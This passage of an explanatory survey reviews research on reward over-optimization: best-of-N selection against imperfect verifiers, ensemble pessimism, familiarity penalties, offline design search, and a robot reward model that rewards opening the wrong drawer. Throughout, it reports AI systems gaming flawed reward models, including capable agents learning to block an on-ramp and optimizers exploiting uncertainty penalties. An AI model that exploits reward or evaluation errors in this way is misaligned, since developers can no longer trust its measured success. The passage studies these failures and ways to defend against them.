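Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fit almost equally well, so the exact law is uncertain, but growth is very slow under both.

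The gold model in these experiments is only a stand-in for people. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, used an exact check instead. Each task was to find a hidden program made of four arithmetic steps, such as "add 1" or "square". The exact check runs a candidate program on eight inputs and counts the correct outputs. The learned verifier uses only the program's length and which steps and pairs of steps it contains. They trained it on 1,000 labeled programs for each task.

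A random program got 0.079 of the outputs right. With the exact check, the best-of-N score rose steadily with N and reached 0.83 at N = 2,048. With the learned verifier, the true score peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, though the verifier's own score was still rising. The true score with the learned verifier was 64 percent of the score with the exact check at N = 16, and 13 percent at N = 2,048.

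The verifier was deliberately crude. When Reddy and Karmakar repeated the test with about 10 billion possible programs, the learned verifier's results leveled off instead of falling. So a decline isn't inevitable, but a designer who sees only the learned score can't tell whether results have started to fall.

A more capable system may also exploit the same error more. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes on nine faulty, hand-written rewards. For five of the nine, true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. In a traffic simulation like the one Laidlaw and colleagues used, only the larger networks learned to block the on-ramp. Gao and colleagues found no such effect when they compared two sizes of language model. But they warned that their models were too weak to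 manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might fail for models that could.

### Subtracting uncertainty

Pessimistic scoring takes four steps:

1. Score every candidate with the reward model.
2. Estimate how uncertain each score is.
3. Subtract the uncertainty, multiplied by some weight λ.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest remaining score.

Suppose an ordinary answer scores 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and a strange one scores 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 1, the adjusted scores are 0.7 and 0.5, so the ordinary answer wins, but the strange one wins for any λ below 0.5. If the amount subtracted is large enough that no candidate's adjusted score exceeds its true value, the earlier guarantee for one-sided errors applies.

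The second step is the hard one. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out that a standard reward model outputs a single number, with no principled measure of how far to trust it. The usual remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately. Where they disagree, at least one must be wrong.

Hahami and colleagues show that several ways of combining an ensemble's scores come from one formula. If β is the weight of the KL penalty and r is the score from one model, the pessimistic score is

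−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E averages over the models. Suppose three models score an answer at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. If β is very large, the formula gives their average, 0.6. If β is close to zero, it gives the lowest score, 0.1. At β = 0.5 it gives 0.46, which is close to the average minus the variance divided by 2β. A designer who penalizes distance from the reference only lightly should therefore pay more attention to the least favorable model.

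Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, apply the idea to language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They train several models on separate parts of the data. For each answer, they take the lowest adjusted probability that any of the models gives it, then rescale these values to add up to 1. The method consistently beat the standard one on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and also did well at 34 billion. Its guarantee covers only problems with finitely many prompts and answers.

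Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator also gives each answer its lowest probability, but it uses the remaining probability to ask for help. Rescaling the lowest probabilities to add up to 1 removes that protection. If they originally add up to only 0.01, and a harmful answer has 0.001 of that, rescaling raises the harmful answer's probability to 10 percent.

Ensembles can't detect an error that all their members share. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, cite earlier research in which ensembles reduced but did not eliminate the exploitation of reward models. They also consider ensembles too expensive for most developers, since each good reward model costs about as much to train as a language model.

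### Lower bounds for new designs

Engineers face a similar problem when they use only records of past experiments to look for a better material or robot. They fit a model to the records, then search for the design with the highest predicted performance. According to *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026), the model's errors accumulate as the search moves away from the recorded designs.

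Trabucco and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, build the pessimism into the model. During training, they search for designs that the model scores highly and lower those scores, to keep the model from overrating unfamiliar designs near the data. Their method beat several earlier methods at choosing robot shapes, controller settings and superconducting materials.

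Later work has tried other ways to keep the search from exploiting the scoring model's errors. *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning* trains a model whose internal representations look the same for optimized designs as for recorded ones. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) describes methods that train models to rank designs rather than predict exact values, and others that learn to generate promising designs directly, without a scoring model.

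An engineer using these methods still can't tell whether a particular design is good enough. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, calculates a lower bound for each proposed design and accepts the design only if the bound exceeds a target. The calculation gives more weight to past designs that resemble what the optimizer proposes. In a synthetic test, Choi aimed for bounds that held 90 percent of the time, and they held 99 percent of the time. Bounds from a standard method that ignored the difference between past and proposed designs held only 41.6 percent of the time.

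The safer method certified only 16.7 percent of the designs from an aggressive search and rejected the rest, some of which may have met the target. Rejecting so many is a serious drawback if trying a design takes little time or money, but it may be justified for a bridge or a drug.

### Penalizing unusual answers

Yu and colleagues measure unfamiliarity with one reward model instead of an ensemble. Some game-playing agents explore by seeking out situations that they predict badly. Yu and colleagues turn this around and avoid answers that a network predicts badly:

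1. The language model answers a set of ordinary questions.
2. The reward model reads the answers, and the researchers record its internal activity partway through the network.
3. They train a second network to predict that activity.
4. For a new answer, they measure the squared error of the prediction, which should be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones.
5. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward and choose the answer with the highest result.

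They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter language model and a small reward model, sampling up to 512 answers per question. They trained the second network on answers to the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The tests used new GSM8K questions, the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and the difficult reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard.

| Test | Selection by | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
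|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Familiarity | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| GSM8K | Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Reward | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Familiarity | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| MATH-500 | Both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Familiarity | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline. In Yu and colleagues' figures, accuracy with the penalty still fell slightly as N grew, from 82.6 to 81.1 percent, although they write that it improves steadily.

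Familiarity accounted for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. At N = 512 on GSM8K, adding the reward to familiarity raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, and on the other two tests it lowered accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence for choosing typical answers than for repairing a reward model.

Part of the gain came from formatting. GSM8K answers had to end with the result in a fixed form, and Yu and colleagues explain that choosing familiar answers filters out those that don't follow this format. In one example, the reward model gave a high score to a long, wrong answer about laundry that lacked the required ending. The penalty moved it to 996th place out of 1,000. For another question, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. A simple format check might produce some of the same improvement.

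The strength of the penalty affected accuracy, but its exact value was not critical. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2 percent with the reward alone, 76.0 percent when familiarity had 40 percent of the weight, 81.0 percent when it had 80 percent, and 79.8 percent with familiarity alone. When the second network predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activity, accuracy never exceeded 74.9 percent.

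The two most accurate predictors were worse detectors than four less accurate ones. They finished at 78.4 and 80.2 percent, while the other four finished between 81.3 and 82.2. A network that predicts everything well also predicts unusual answers well, so they no longer stand out. The method therefore needs the second network to be accurate but not too accurate, and a designer has to find the right level by testing.

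Yu and colleagues also prove that their pessimistic selection method beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting, where answers are points drawn from a bell curve in many dimensions and the reward model is wrong only in the unfamiliar directions. The loss from pessimistic selection stays below a limit that doesn't depend on N, while the loss from best-of-N grows like the square root of log N.

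However, ordinary selection never gets worse in this setting. If the error varies as much as true quality does, ordinary selection achieves about 71 percent of the best possible gain at every N, so it keeps improving as N grows. The theory therefore doesn't explain the fall from 79.3 to 71.5 percent. It also assumes there are no errors on familiar answers.

### When every candidate comes from the model

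The BIG-Bench Hard result looks like strong support for preferring familiar answers. The most familiar of 512 answers was right 22.1 percent of the time. A single random answer can't have been right more than about 17.3 percent of the time, because the tests included N = 1, where there is nothing to select. The second network had learned only from school mathematics, but it did better than random selection on very different tasks.

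However, most of the protection against bizarre answers came from sampling all 512 candidates from the language model in the ordinary way. Picking the best of 512 can raise an answer's probability at most 512-fold, so a bizarre answer that the model would write once in a billion tries would be picked at most about once in two million, even if it had the best familiarity score of all possible texts.

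The experiment shows that familiarity is useful for ranking answers the model might ordinarily give, but not that the text with the best familiarity score is a good answer, or even a normal one. The text that the second network predicts best might be as useless as the empty translations that scored as most likely.

The result for the reward model is more worrying, because its choices were right only 1.7 percent of the time even with the same cap of 512. A cap on density ratios gives little protection when overrated answers are common. If 2 percent of ordinary answers had some flaw that made the reward model score them above all others, best-of-512 would select one of them more than 99.99 percent of the time.

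Combining the reward model with familiarity then halved accuracy, from 22.1 to 11.0 percent. The combined method is meant for designers who don't know that the reward model has failed, since those who knew would ignore it. On BIG-Bench Hard, the method recovered less than half of the accuracy lost by using the reward model instead of familiarity alone.

Favoring familiar answers can also mean losing correct ones, and average accuracy can fail to show this. Suppose a model finds an original and correct solution once in 500 tries, and its usual solutions are wrong. With 512 samples, it has about a 64 percent chance of finding the original one at least once, but a penalty on unusual answers will tend to discard it. Yu and colleagues criticize chi-squared pessimism for penalizing unusual answers whether or not the reward model is wrong about them. Their own penalty has the same problem to some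 extent, because prediction error measures how unusual an answer is rather than how wrong its score is.

The size of the models also limits the evidence. In Huang, Block and colleagues' tests, pessimistic sampling mattered less with a strong reward model, at least at ordinary values of N, so penalizing unfamiliarity may matter less when the reward model is strong.

### Familiar mistakes

Penalizing unfamiliarity works only if the reward model's mistakes are mostly about unfamiliar outcomes. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found a clear exception. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and trained it with Robometer, a reward model that judges from camera images whether the robot has succeeded. They also trained it on the simulator's record of the robot's progress on the task.

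| Training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Robometer would have pleased a developer who watched only the success rate. Testing the reward model beforehand wouldn't have revealed the problem either. The model scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, because in most failures hardly anything moved, which made them easy to recognize. But it scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54 percent of the time.

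The exponential rule that describes training with a KL penalty explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more likely if its average score is above the average for all the robot's attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Training therefore favored the two outcomes almost equally, and attempts that achieved nothing became rarer.

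The problem also occurred on a physical robot. Robometer training raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures from 8.3 to 24.2 percent, compared with 10.0 percent after training on true completion.

A familiarity penalty would probably not have helped. To stop wrong-drawer openings from becoming more common, the penalty would have to lower their score by about 0.29 more than it lowered the score of an average attempt. But the untrained robot opened the wrong drawer almost as often as the right one, so a network trained on that robot's typical behavior should not rate this as unusual. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer based on the same behavior could also open the wrong drawer every time.

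Because such mistakes are common, developers can look for them before training. Luo and colleagues run the untrained robot a few hundred times, label the outcomes, and compare each kind of failure's average score with that of the outcomes it could replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block while a similar cube stood nearby. In one arrangement, Robometer's average score was 0.67 for stacks of the wrong cube and 0.55 for stacks of the right one. Luo and colleagues predicted that the error would become more frequent, and its rate rose from 20 to 69 percent with training. In two other arrangements, they predicted no increase, and the error disappeared.

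The check predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It needs between 120 and 512 labeled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run. It can't detect mistakes too rare to appear in those attempts, which are the kind an unfamiliarity penalty targets.

Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward. After each attempt, they used the simulator to put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it started, then had Robometer score the new images. If the robot had opened the wrong drawer, the new images looked as if it had done nothing. With this reward, the robot's results in the drawer task were almost the same as with a reward for true completion. In the stacking task, the wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. The repair needs no human labels, but someone has to specify which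 objects matter.

### Optimizing against the penalty

An uncertainty estimate is also a proxy, so a system trained on the adjusted score gains by finding outcomes that the reward model overrates and the penalty fails to flag. Small changes to unfamiliar images fooled a standard detector almost every time. Yu and colleagues did not train a model against their penalty, so their results provide little evidence of how well it would work in such training.

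*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) trains agents with a penalty that lowers the reward wherever an ensemble's members disagree or human judgments vary widely. In small grid worlds, the agents exploited reward errors 93.6 percent less often. But a language model that can write any text has far more places to look for errors the penalty misses than an agent in a grid world does.

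*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies reasoning models that first learn from fixed data and then continue training on their own answers. It reports that models that stayed closer to their reference in the first stage exploited the reward model more in the second, once the reward model had to score unfamiliar answers. Developers often assume that such models will be safer in the second stage.

Developers can make unfamiliar outcomes familiar, instead of penalizing them, by retraining the reward model as the system changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, and retraining the reward model after each, would add βd log k to their formula for reinforcement learning. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, an assumption they did not test.

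Reddy and Karmakar compared keeping a reward model fixed with repeatedly retraining it on real results for 10 percent of the programs. With the fixed model, the true reward, measured by running the programs, fell by 90 percent during training. With retraining, the true reward ended up six times as high as with the fixed model. In their selection experiments, labeling the programs the optimizer preferred was about ten times as efficient as labeling random ones.

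The effect of retraining a reward model depends on where the new labels come from. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update a reward model during training without new human judgments. They give it access to the language model's internal activity and retrain it to prefer the answers it already scored highest over those it scored lowest. This raised the language model's win rate in a standard comparison of chatbots by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. But if the reward model overrates a strange answer, retraining it on its own ranking may strengthen the mistake.

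Real results don't have this weakness, but they are available only after somebody has tried an outcome or examined it closely enough to judge it. Running a faulty program in a sandbox takes almost no effort and does almost no harm. But to learn that a burrito is poisoned, the reward model would need a result from a laboratory test or from the person who ate it.
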